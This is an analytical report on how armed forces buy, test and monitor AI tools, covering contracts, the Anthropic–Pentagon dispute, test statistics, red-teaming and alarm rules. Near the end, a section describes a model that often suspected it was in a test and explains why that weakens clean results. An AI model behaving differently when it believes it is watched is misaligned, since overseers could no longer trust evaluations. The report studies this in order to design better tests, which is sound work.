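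- **Requirements and contract terms.** Officials struggled to define what they wanted precisely enough to hold a vendor to it.
- **Testing.** The systems vary so much that no universal test exists, and they need testing after the award as well as before.
- **Price.** Buyers found it hard to predict costs, especially for the computing that a system needs once it is running.

Maven is the clearest military example of missing requirements. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted the new capabilities as quickly as possible. That haste helped produce a widely used system, so the early contracts were not a plain failure. But officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the image-analysis programme, later found that they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. If a contract sets no accuracy requirement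 for snow, a vendor whose model does badly in snow has not breached it. Officials are now adding performance measures before they award follow-on contracts.

FEMA faced the same trade-off between speed and control. To meet its deadlines, it bought a planning tool through an existing contract whose terms did not let it require the vendor to test the tool after the award. FEMA staff also noticed that the model in its damage-assessment tool had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected errors on pictures from regions outside its training data. They told the vendor but kept no record of it. FEMA has since retired both tools.

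#### Service or product

Most of the contracts GAO reviewed were for services, in which the vendor keeps supplying the AI's outputs and maintaining the system, rather than for finished software. GAO concludes that a service is often the better choice because AI needs continual assessment. Officials who ran some of the most sophisticated systems also said that the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithm.

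GAO's reasoning is partly that AI systems, as federal law defines them, keep learning from new data. Deployed Claude models do not, but even an unchanging model needs rechecking as conditions change.

If the force bought the site-ranking tool as a service, the supplier would retrain it regularly but could also raise the price, change the model or leave. Buying it as a product would let the force freeze a version it has tested, but that version would slowly go out of date. The force could buy a service and add the right to keep running any approved version for, say, a year after the supplier withdraws it.

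Recurring software fees can become very expensive. For the Army's planned XM-30 infantry combat vehicle, vendors proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year for software that improves targeting. Across the fleet, this would have added more than $500 million a year to the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected the proposal and is looking for a cheaper way to license the software. The General Services Administration chose to pay by use for its chatbot platform because it expects most employees to use it lightly. Paying by use would suit a combat vehicle less well than an office tool, because the vehicle's bills would peak in wartime.

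### The federal guidance and its gap

In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued M-25-22, its guidance to federal agencies on buying AI. Under it, agencies should involve experts from several fields in a purchase, ask bidders for clear licences and prices, and write terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on a single vendor. OMB encourages them to test a product before awarding a contract. If they run their own evaluation, they should use data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles the data the system will process in use. The poor-imagery clause above follows the same principle.

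The Defense Department must follow M-25-22 for much of its ordinary buying, but the guidance does not apply to AI acquired as part of a national security system. The California court notes that, by law, these systems include those used for intelligence activities, for the command and control of forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. The guidance therefore generally excludes the systems whose mistakes could kill people. It would normally cover software that schedules repairs to office buildings, but almost certainly not the site-ranking tool, which is used for intelligence work.

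An armed force can copy the same terms into an exempt contract, but its buyers would need to know them. In 2022 the department planned a toolkit with standard clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights, and it was reportedly still working on it in September 2025.

### Do military software accidents begin with the purchase?

A precise contract clause can still specify the wrong thing if nobody asked the people who will use the system. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that many military software accidents originate in this failure to consult users, sometimes decades before the accident. Armed forces have typically bought software by the "waterfall" method: they fix the requirements, then the contractor designs, builds, tests and delivers. Operators give feedback only near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation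 mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage.

He describes three ways late feedback leads to accidents. Contractors produce confusing controls, such as an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect could reportedly change its settings. Developers fail to foresee how people will use the system. Operators may discover a hazard too late for the system to be redesigned.

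One of his main cases is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software, which let sailors transfer steering from one touch-screen station to another. The crew did this by accident and believed they had lost steering altogether. The Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on people trained on older equipment.

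Ding uses the 2021 evacuation of Kabul as a contrasting case. Software for the airlift came from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that works in short cycles and revises its programs as users report problems. Ding takes the software's performance as evidence that this approach reduces safety risks.

Two older theories explain such accidents differently. According to normal accidents theory, failures are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, so a small fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Its best evidence comes from cases like the 1979 false warning of a Soviet nuclear attack, caused by a coincidence that hardly anyone could have predicted. High reliability theorists reply that some organisations, such as the US Navy's nuclear submarine and carrier crews, run dangerous technology safely for years because they defer to experts and learn from mistakes.

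Ding objects that both theories consider only what happens after the system enters service. His strongest counterexample is from the 1991 Gulf War, when a timing error kept a missile defence battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Complexity does not explain the failure, because the cause was simple and known. Ding thinks a better Army culture would not have prevented it either, but this is less convincing, because an organisation devoted to learning from failures might well have warned its crews in time.

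In the McCain case, NTSB accident investigators mainly blamed poor Navy oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. That finding fits high reliability theory at least as well as it fits Ding's theory. Kabul is a single success, and there is no similar airlift run on software developed by the waterfall method to compare it with. The evidence supports Ding's claim that purchasing is a neglected cause of accidents, but it doesn't show that purchasing matters more than training or complexity.

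Ding's argument poses a problem for buyers of commercial AI. He suggests that commercial firms may bring better habits, since many already work in short cycles, but that adapting an off-the-shelf product to operators' feedback may cost too much. A force that licenses a finished model gets involved even later than the users in his cases, because the developer has already made the basic design choices for other customers. The force can still shape the system around the model. Analysts could try the site-ranking tool before the force fixes its requirements, and they might ask for each picture's date to appear on the screen. The contract could then fund a set number of changes in the first year and give analysts direct contact with the supplier's engineers.

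### The Anthropic dispute

Suppliers also use contracts to limit what the customer may do. Anthropic relaxed its usual rules for the Pentagon, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

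In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include similar language. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

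Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused a law that Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems.

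The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September it upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain,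 even though the California court found the wider ban unlawful.

#### Who should set the limits?

The department argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a force cannot depend on a company with a veto. Its research chief, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also said the company had expected the department to call for permission whenever it needed an exception. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might "pull the plug" over its ideological views, as Axios put it in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the department and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of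 a system the military relies on.

Anthropic argues that it knows how its models fail. Chief executive Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance laws predate what AI makes possible. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company's request for a rehearing argues that the September ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026) adds in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words indicate a narrower threat.

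The fear of sabotage looks weak given the evidence in the California case. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach, change or shut down a deployed model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The worry about future supply is more reasonable, since a company can decline to provide its next model. Lawfare found real concerns about vendor reliability but serious legal problems with the designation. A buyer can address much of this concern in the contract, for instance by requiring the supplier to support an approved version for a year after either side ends the agreement. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to replace Claude, which suggests how long such a change takes.

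Whether Claude is reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare is partly a technical question, so a contract could prohibit that use until the model passes a test both sides have agreed on. But no test can settle whether a government should carry out mass surveillance, because a perfectly accurate system might make the surveillance more troubling. Legislators are better placed to decide that than a company or a purchasing office, but until they do, a supplier may reasonably decline to sell its model for mass surveillance.

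#### Google's and OpenAI's terms

Other companies accepted the Pentagon's wording, though their terms differed. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but that the contract refers to existing law and policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also said it would keep control of its safety filters, run the models only in the cloud and involve employees with security clearances. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

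Google's terms, as The Information reported them in April 2026, also allow any lawful government purpose. They include a statement that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful operations and must help adjust its filters when the government asks.

On these accounts, OpenAI relies more on technical control and Google more on a statement of intent. Technical control could stop a prohibited use that a written limit alone would not, but it could also block legitimate work at a critical time. These accounts of the contracts are partial, and undisclosed wording could change the comparison.

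### Access for outside assessors

Many of these contract terms depend on facts that only the supplier has, such as where its training images came from or what other customers have complained about. A military force could send its own inspectors, but it may lack people with the necessary expertise, as GAO found. Two AI companies have recently shown that a developer can give outsiders access.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four assessors: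 METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's first results show both the value and the limits of such access. In November it reported that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

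A military buyer would need stronger terms, because these companies gave access voluntarily, and to assessors of general AI risks rather than of weapons or intelligence tools. For the site-ranking tool, the force could choose and pay the assessor and arrange its security clearances. The assessor would see the sources of the training pictures, the test results for each type of building and the incident log. The supplier could remove trade secrets from any public version of the assessor's report, but the force and its overseers would receive the full report. A supplier might refuse these terms, or charge more, if the force is a small customer. The force should therefore agree on access before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

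## Testing before a system is used

A contract can require the site-ranking tool to find at least 80 per cent of military sites in poor pictures, but the force has to test the tool to learn whether it does. One kind of test is not enough, because a tool that does well on a fixed set of pictures may still fail when an enemy hides equipment, or mislead a tired analyst even if it works well by itself. It makes sense to test the software alone first, because that is cheapest, and add attackers and users later.

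### Data the supplier has not seen

A model can score well on its training pictures because it has in effect memorised them, so testers need pictures that the supplier did not use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI in the US military, distinguishes four sets of data. Developers build the model with training data and adjust it with validation data. They share a third set with the government's testers, so that both sides measure the model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth set to themselves. It must not overlap with the others, and it must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

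Under the UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), a separate team checks the model on the team's own data, which should come from a separate collection effort where possible. If the test data is instead a random part of the same batch of satellite pictures used for training, it will share the training data's season, region and camera. A model could then do well on the test and still fail on pictures taken in another season.

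It can be hard to know which pictures a general-purpose model has already trained on. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, worked with several sets of vehicle pictures. They could not rule out that the models they used had trained on the pictures from public sources, including videos from Ukraine. Only the unpublished pictures, from sites in France and Norway, were certain to be new to the models. A force should therefore test with pictures it has never published, on its own computers if it can, so that the supplier does not receive copies.

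Secret test data also loses value with use. If a supplier submits ten versions and learns the score of each, it can keep the one that happens to suit the test pictures. Adding new pictures over time reduces this problem, but they will not reveal a failure that depends on something none of them show, such as a new type of camouflage.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the force tests the tool on 300 hospitals and it flags none of them as military. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, and a higher rate would make such a run even less likely. The force can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. The general rule, for n independent trials without a failure, is:

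95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Claim the force wants to support | Clean trials needed | Clean trials needed for five conditions tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below about 5% | 60 | 300 |
| Below about 1% | 300 | 1,500 |
| Below about 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 |

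If the force divides 300 trials among five conditions, it has only 60 for each, so the most it can claim for any one condition is a failure rate below about 5 per cent. If one trial fails, the force needs about 475 trials instead of 300 to support a claim of "below 1 per cent".

A test that allows no failures can also reject good suppliers' tools. A tool that wrongly flags one hospital in 10,000 has a tenth of the error rate that a 0.1 per cent limit allows, yet it has about a one in four chance of making at least one error in 3,000 trials and so failing the test. A larger test that allows a few failures would be fairer, but it costs more.

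The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and this is easy to get wrong. A province may have only 30 hospitals, so a tester might photograph each one ten times to reach 300 pictures. If the tool recognises a hospital by the red cross on its roof, it will probably get all ten pictures right, and the last nine add little information. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials such a sample is worth with this formula:

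effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of pictures of each hospital, and ρ measures how alike the results for one hospital are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different hospitals) to 1 (identical).

| Similarity of results for the same hospital (ρ) | Effective trials from 300 pictures | What 300 clean results support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | Below about 1% |
| 0.5 | 55 | Below about 5.5% |
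| 1 | 30 | Below about 10% |

Real military test data often contains many pictures but few independent examples. Alblas and colleagues used 289 pictures from Ukraine that came from just three videos, and another 1,813 pictures that came from 80 videos recorded during two campaigns. Frames from one video tend to share the same weather, camera and surroundings. The 289 pictures may therefore be little more useful than three independent trials for predicting how a model would do on a fourth video from Ukraine.

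Browne and Bailey think an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, especially for safety-critical functions. Simulation makes that many tests practical, but one mistake in the simulator can affect all of them. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a model may react to features of artificial data that a person would not notice. Simulated trials are more convincing if the military has compared some of them with real ones.

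### Results by condition

Separate results for each condition can reveal a weakness that an average hides, and the buyer can reweight them to match its own mix of conditions. When Alblas and colleagues used a commercially developed model to classify the vehicles in the Ukraine videos, it was right 81 per cent of the time on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third. They attribute the variation to video quality.

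Testers can separate only the conditions they think of, so the TNO team tried to find others automatically. Their software converts each test picture into numbers that represent its content, then subtracts the average for that type of object so that the remaining numbers mostly represent the surroundings. It then groups similar pictures, and a language model describes what each group has in common. If a classifier makes most of its errors in one group, that group's description may suggest the cause.

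On photographs of dogs, this method identified faults such as blur and snow that the researchers had added on purpose. It grouped pictures of military vehicles by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped. The researchers conclude that the method could speed up human testers' work but cannot yet replace them.

Combinations of conditions are harder to cover. A tool may work at dusk and in snow but fail in snow at dusk. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and 300 clean trials of each would take 9,600 pictures. The force will usually have to test only the combinations that are most likely or most dangerous.

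The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests across a system's "operational design domain", the range of conditions it is meant to work in, including the edges. Developers must also show that the system behaves safely outside that range. The site-ranking tool, for example, could mark a picture as unreadable instead of guessing.

### Red-teaming

Ordinary test pictures show how the tool copes with the world as it is, but an enemy will try to change what the tool sees. Red-teamers might put dummy antennas on a warehouse or cover trucks with nets. The Department of Defense requires its live-fire testing, which examines how systems stand up to attack, to cover four techniques against AI:

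- poisoning, or tampering with the data behind a model;
- evasion, or deceiving a model into giving wrong results;
- interrogation, or questioning a system to obtain information;
- extraction, or retrieving specific information from data.

The Pentagon's AI office has tried red-teaming on medical uses of language models. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts used fictional patients to test three models on summarising patients' notes and giving medical advice. They reported more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases, some related to demographics, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025). The office did not name the models or give many details.

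The participants were looking for problems, and the 800 they found are only possible ones, so the figure is not a failure rate. The individual findings are more useful than the total. The office plans to turn them into test data for judging future suppliers, and it is writing a playbook so that other parts of the department can run similar exercises.

Red-teaming can prove that a failure is possible but not that none exists, because the team may never think of the trick the enemy will use. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, advises in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* that testers who find no negative evidence "probably haven't looked hard enough".

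Separate teams can also miss weaknesses that neither is assigned to check. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that two groups check separately. Security testers look for familiar software flaws, while a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether a misleading pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously.

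### Trials with real users

Operational testing also includes the people who will use the tool. The Department of Defense tells its testers to measure how much work the system can handle, how well users can predict and interpret its actions, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. A trial of the site-ranking tool could therefore reveal problems that tests of the software alone would miss, such as a confusing screen, an unmanageable queue or analysts who trust the scores too much.

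These trials are poor at finding rare problems because they involve few people. Suppose ten analysts each review 18 sites a day for ten working days. The trial produces 1,800 reviews, but from only ten people. If one analyst in 20 habitually approves flags without looking at the picture, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the trial includes nobody who does this.

A short trial may also end before users become complacent, as Uber's safety driver did, and users may be more careful while testers are watching. The trial should include some events that depart from the script, because the Army's Patriot crews kept making errors during such events.

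### Retesting after an update

Updating a system can make earlier test results invalid. The UK Ministry of Defence requires testers to check both new and existing behaviour after an update, partly to catch "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. Even retraining on the same data can produce a different model, because training involves chance.

The force could save time by running both versions on the same pictures and examining only the sites that only one of them flags. In the earlier example of an update, the new version flagged 25 more schools and 25 fewer warehouses, so their flags must differ on at least 50 sites. At 20 minutes per site, an analyst could check 50 sites in about 17 hours, rather than the 195 hours needed for all 585 flags, and would easily notice the extra schools.

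This comparison misses any error that both versions make, so the force still needs some tests with known answers. It should also repeat the red-teaming and the user trial after a major change, because an update that alters the scores or the screen may change how analysts behave. The Pentagon's target of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their release leaves little time for this testing unless much of it is automated.

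### What the US and UK rules cover

The American manual is binding on the whole Department of Defense, but as issued in December 2024 it does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The department intended to add these once test methods had matured. The manual's procedures suit the site-ranking tool, which learned from labelled pictures, but they do not cover the chatbots on GenAI.mil.

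Other documents fill part of the gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports testing during development, but such guidance is generally optional. Kapusta and colleagues, some of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, have proposed a framework that also covers generative AI. Developers would have to state explicitly what a system will do and which risks are acceptable, support each claim with evidence, and plan how to keep that evidence current after fielding. The researchers expect clear requirements to make fielding faster as well as safer, but they acknowledge that testers may need more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

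The British directive covers AI in general. The ministry must have as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it develops itself, and the armed forces must not adopt a system that is too risky because nobody can test it adequately. But the cover note describes the directive as an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A project can therefore fall short of the rules for a time if its team understands the risk and has a plan to comply.

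#### How safe is safe enough?

A test result is useful only if someone has decided what failure rate is acceptable. The British directive allows developers to argue that an AI system is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a standard for safety-critical military AI, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do.

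A tool might make half as many mistakes as the analysts it assists but make nearly all of them on hospitals, and a force that compared only averages would count this as an improvement. If the force instead sets a fixed limit and the tool narrowly fails it, the force could be left with unaided analysts who do worse. The force can require the tool both to perform better overall than current practice and to stay below a set limit for the errors that could kill people.

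### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The armed services run their own operational tests, and a central office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether those tests are adequate. In May 2025, the Defense Secretary ordered this office to cut its workforce and drop any function that the law did not require. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list that year.

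GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. This evidence comes largely from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office, and it does not show that any particular faulty weapon reached troops. But losing specialists is a serious problem when AI requires new test methods.

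GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) notes that major weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years in 2019. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing, but GAO says testing exposes plans that were unrealistic from the start.

They recommend four practices used by leading companies:

- involving testers in the first decisions about a programme;
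- testing in repeated short cycles, beginning with a basic version;
- using digital twins, which are virtual copies of a product;
- asking users for feedback throughout.

The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. In November 2025 the Defense Secretary ordered faster fielding, more adaptable testing and less test oversight. Faster fielding and more adaptable testing are compatible with GAO's advice, but repeated testing still needs people who can tell whether each round was good enough.

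### Anduril's failed tests

Failures during development can be hard to judge, as with those of Anduril, which makes autonomous drones and boats. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* summarises press reports from November 2025. Two of the company's Altius drones crashed in tests, and an anti-drone system started a large fire. Its unmanned boats stopped responding to commands during a Navy exercise, which led to warnings of possible loss of life. Forces in Ukraine stopped using some of its drones after they crashed and proved vulnerable to jamming.

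The company replied that failure is part of development. This is a reasonable defence of a crash on a test range, because tests are supposed to find faults, and a company that never reported any would deserve suspicion. A faulty engine or radio link could also cause a crash, so these cases are not necessarily evidence of a problem with the AI.

The company's defence is weaker for the failures in Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the drones, and for any test that endangers bystanders or other ships. To judge that defence, a buyer would need to see what the company changed after each failure and whether the fault disappeared in new tests.

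A company that fixes a fault during testing should not discard the failure and still count the successes that came before it. Suppose a drone makes 200 clean flights, crashes, receives new control software and makes another 100 clean flights. If the company excludes the crash because it has fixed the fault, it must also exclude the first 200 flights, because they tested the old software. The remaining 100 clean flights support a failure rate below about 3 per cent, while 300 would support one below about 1 per cent.

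### Test first or learn in use?

Supporters of rapid fielding point out that while the site-ranking tool waits for approval, analysts continue to search 10,000 sites without it. Tests can also go out of date before they finish. In Ukraine, both sides keep changing their jamming and camouflage, and no test range can fully reproduce what a drone will meet at the front next month. Companies that take part in the "Test in Ukraine" programme can quickly find out what their products meet there and improve them.

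Testing could also be faster. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should adapt its test-safety rules because the failure of an uncrewed system poses a different risk to human life from the failure of a crewed one. This is an argument for making tests more efficient, not for skipping them. Having no crew on board does not make a drone safer for civilians near its target.

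Learning in use works best when failures are obvious and the supplier can fix them quickly. A drone crew can see that jamming has brought down its aircraft, but if the site-ranking tool misses a military site or flags a clinic, the force may never find out. Rare errors are also slow to appear. If the tool wrongly flags one hospital in 1,000 and scans 40 new ones a week, the first such error will take about 25 weeks on average. Ukraine accepts these risks because it is fighting for survival, while a country at peace has more time to test.

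The force could get some of the benefits of real use without relying on the tool. It could run the tool on live pictures for several weeks while analysts work as before, without seeing its output, and then compare the two sets of results. This would expose the tool to current weather and enemy tricks, but it would not show how analysts behave when they have the tool's scores, so a user trial would still have to follow.

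### Have benchmarks displaced field tests?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, which lets people compare models cheaply. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced established safety engineering with looser evaluations, while keeping terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming". They object that these technologists now also decide how much risk is acceptable. For nuclear power, elected representatives and regulators helped make that decision. Benchmark scores do not specify an acceptable level of risk, whereas Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the everyday risks people already accept.

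The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues for benchmarks designed for defence. Such benchmarks could screen out weak products before the military spends money on them, and reveal dangerous behaviour early. They are also quick to repeat after a system is updated.

The two positions can be reconciled, because buyers can use a benchmark to rule out a bad model even though a good score does not prove that a model is ready for use. CNAS notes that technical measures may not correspond directly to performance in operations. For example, the site-ranking tool could top a benchmark for recognising vehicles and still fail because an analyst misreads its scores. Khlaaf and West's warning is most persuasive for general-purpose models, because the American manual has no operational test procedure for them and a benchmark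 may be the only result a buyer has. For other weapons, the evidence shows weaker oversight, but not that benchmarks have replaced field tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing relies on a system behaving in use as it did in the test. This is less certain with the newest general-purpose models. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews. It treats audits before deployment as one of the main ways to oversee advanced AI and examines how such oversight could weaken.

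The institute has also found that one recent model often suspected it was in a test. This does not prove that suspicion made the model behave better. But if suspicion does affect behaviour, a clean result is weak evidence of what the model will do when it takes a task to be real. Suppose testers run 300 trials without a failure, and the model considers that it may be in a test in 96 per cent of them. Only 12 trials remain as evidence of how it behaves otherwise, and they support a failure rate below about 22 per cent instead of below about 1 per cent. (With so few trials, 3 ÷ n slightly overstates the limit.) Even those 12 may not show how the model behaves when it takes a task to be real, since it could take account of a possible test without saying so.

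A force can make its tests harder to recognise by using real past assignments, with their original documents, typing errors and irrelevant details, instead of invented dilemmas. It can also repeat some trials with small changes that make the test more or less obvious. If the model refuses to alter a target record in the obvious version but alters it in the realistic one, the force should disregard the good results from obvious tests. The site-ranking tool's image model does not reason about whether it is being tested, but a language model that summarises the tool's flags might.

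## Monitoring, stopping and reporting after a system is in use

Tests show how a system performed at one time, under the conditions the testers chose. Those conditions may change once an armed force starts using the site-ranking tool. Snow may fall, the enemy may move its trucks, or the supplier may update the model. The force needs to notice when the tool gets worse, and someone must have the power to stop its use. People must also report what went wrong so that the next buyer can avoid the same mistake.

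### What to watch

Changes in the inputs give the earliest warning, because the force can measure them without knowing whether the tool is right. If a tenth of the pictures were obscured in the supplier's trial and more than half are now, the error rate has probably risen. But measuring the inputs may not reveal dummy antennas on a warehouse, since the picture is as clear as any other.

Reviewers' decisions are harder to interpret, because a fall in the rejection rate may mean that the tool has improved or that analysts have stopped looking properly. Analysts who catch 80 per cent of the false flags reject 396 of the 585 flags, or 68 per cent, while hurried analysts who catch half of the false flags reject 42 per cent. Planted errors can help to show why the rate fell.

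Near misses show which safeguard worked and how close the others came to failing. For example, a system might flag a clinic as a target, and an officer might reject it just before it reaches a target list. Near misses are usually more common than actual harm, but the force will hear of them only if people can report them quickly and without risk to themselves.

Investigators need good records to trace any of these problems to a cause. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) recommends that every AI-assisted recommendation include a timestamp, the model version, the threshold and the supporting evidence. Unapproved tools don't produce these records. Kreps wants commanders to offer approved alternatives, and units to report any unapproved tools they still use.

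Kreps also proposes common rules for acting on a system's confidence. A force could act immediately when confidence is high, but would need human review when it is medium and would collect more information when it is low. These rules would help allies, who currently apply different thresholds to the same kinds of data. But the Air Force's experimental missile detector gave high confidence scores even though most of its answers were wrong, so a force should not let high confidence replace human review until it has checked that the scores are reliable under current conditions.

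### An alarm rule

A random sample of checked sites measures errors directly. The site-ranking tool normally gets about 505 of the 10,000 sites wrong (495 false flags and 10 missed military sites), which is about 5 per cent. Suppose analysts check 100 random sites each week, flagged and unflagged, and raise an alarm if the tool got 10 or more wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly k errors among n sites at an error rate of p is:

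n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Adding up the chances for 10 errors, 11 errors and so on gives the chance of an alarm.

| Alarm rule | False alarm when the error rate is still 5% | No alarm when it has doubled to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more errors in 100 sites | 3% | 45% |
| 8 or more errors in 100 sites | 13% | 21% |
| 30 or more errors in 400 sites | 2% | 4% |

The original rule rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses a doubling of the error rate almost half the time. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms. Only a larger sample reduces both missed problems and false alarms, but it takes longer to check. At 20 minutes a site, checking 400 sites takes 133 hours, compared with 33 hours for 100 sites.

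If the check is repeated every week, the chance of missing a doubling three weeks in a row is about 9 per cent, but there is a 77 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. A single alarm should therefore lead to an immediate second sample, with extra review in the meantime, rather than an automatic shutdown.

The rule is almost useless for detecting missed military sites, because a random sample of 100 sites includes only about one military site. If the tool stopped finding military sites altogether, its overall error rate would rise only from about 5 to 6 per cent. The force needs a separate check using sites it already knows to be military, and separate checks for schools and hospitals.

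### When the truth comes late or never

An alarm based on errors cannot go off until someone knows the right answers. Suppose confirming what was at each sampled site takes six weeks, and the tool scans a new province of 10,000 sites every week. If its error rate doubles, it will produce about 3,000 extra wrong labels before the first confirmed sample arrives. Until then, the force must rely on indirect signs, such as changed inputs, worse results on planted sites, or more disagreement with a source the tool does not use.

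For some sites, the force never finds out whether the tool was right. Suppose that of 100 sampled sites, the tool was right about 76 and wrong about 4, and nobody can verify the other 20. Leaving those out gives an error rate of 4 ÷ 80, or 5 per cent, which looks normal. The true rate could be from 4 to 24 per cent. The unverified sites are likely to be the hard ones, so the force should report the whole range. If the range is too wide to support a decision, the force can use the tool only in places where it can check the answers.

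A strike can destroy the evidence that would show whether the system flagged the target correctly. The force should therefore keep the original picture and the reasons for the decision, and compare them with what residents, journalists and aid groups later report.

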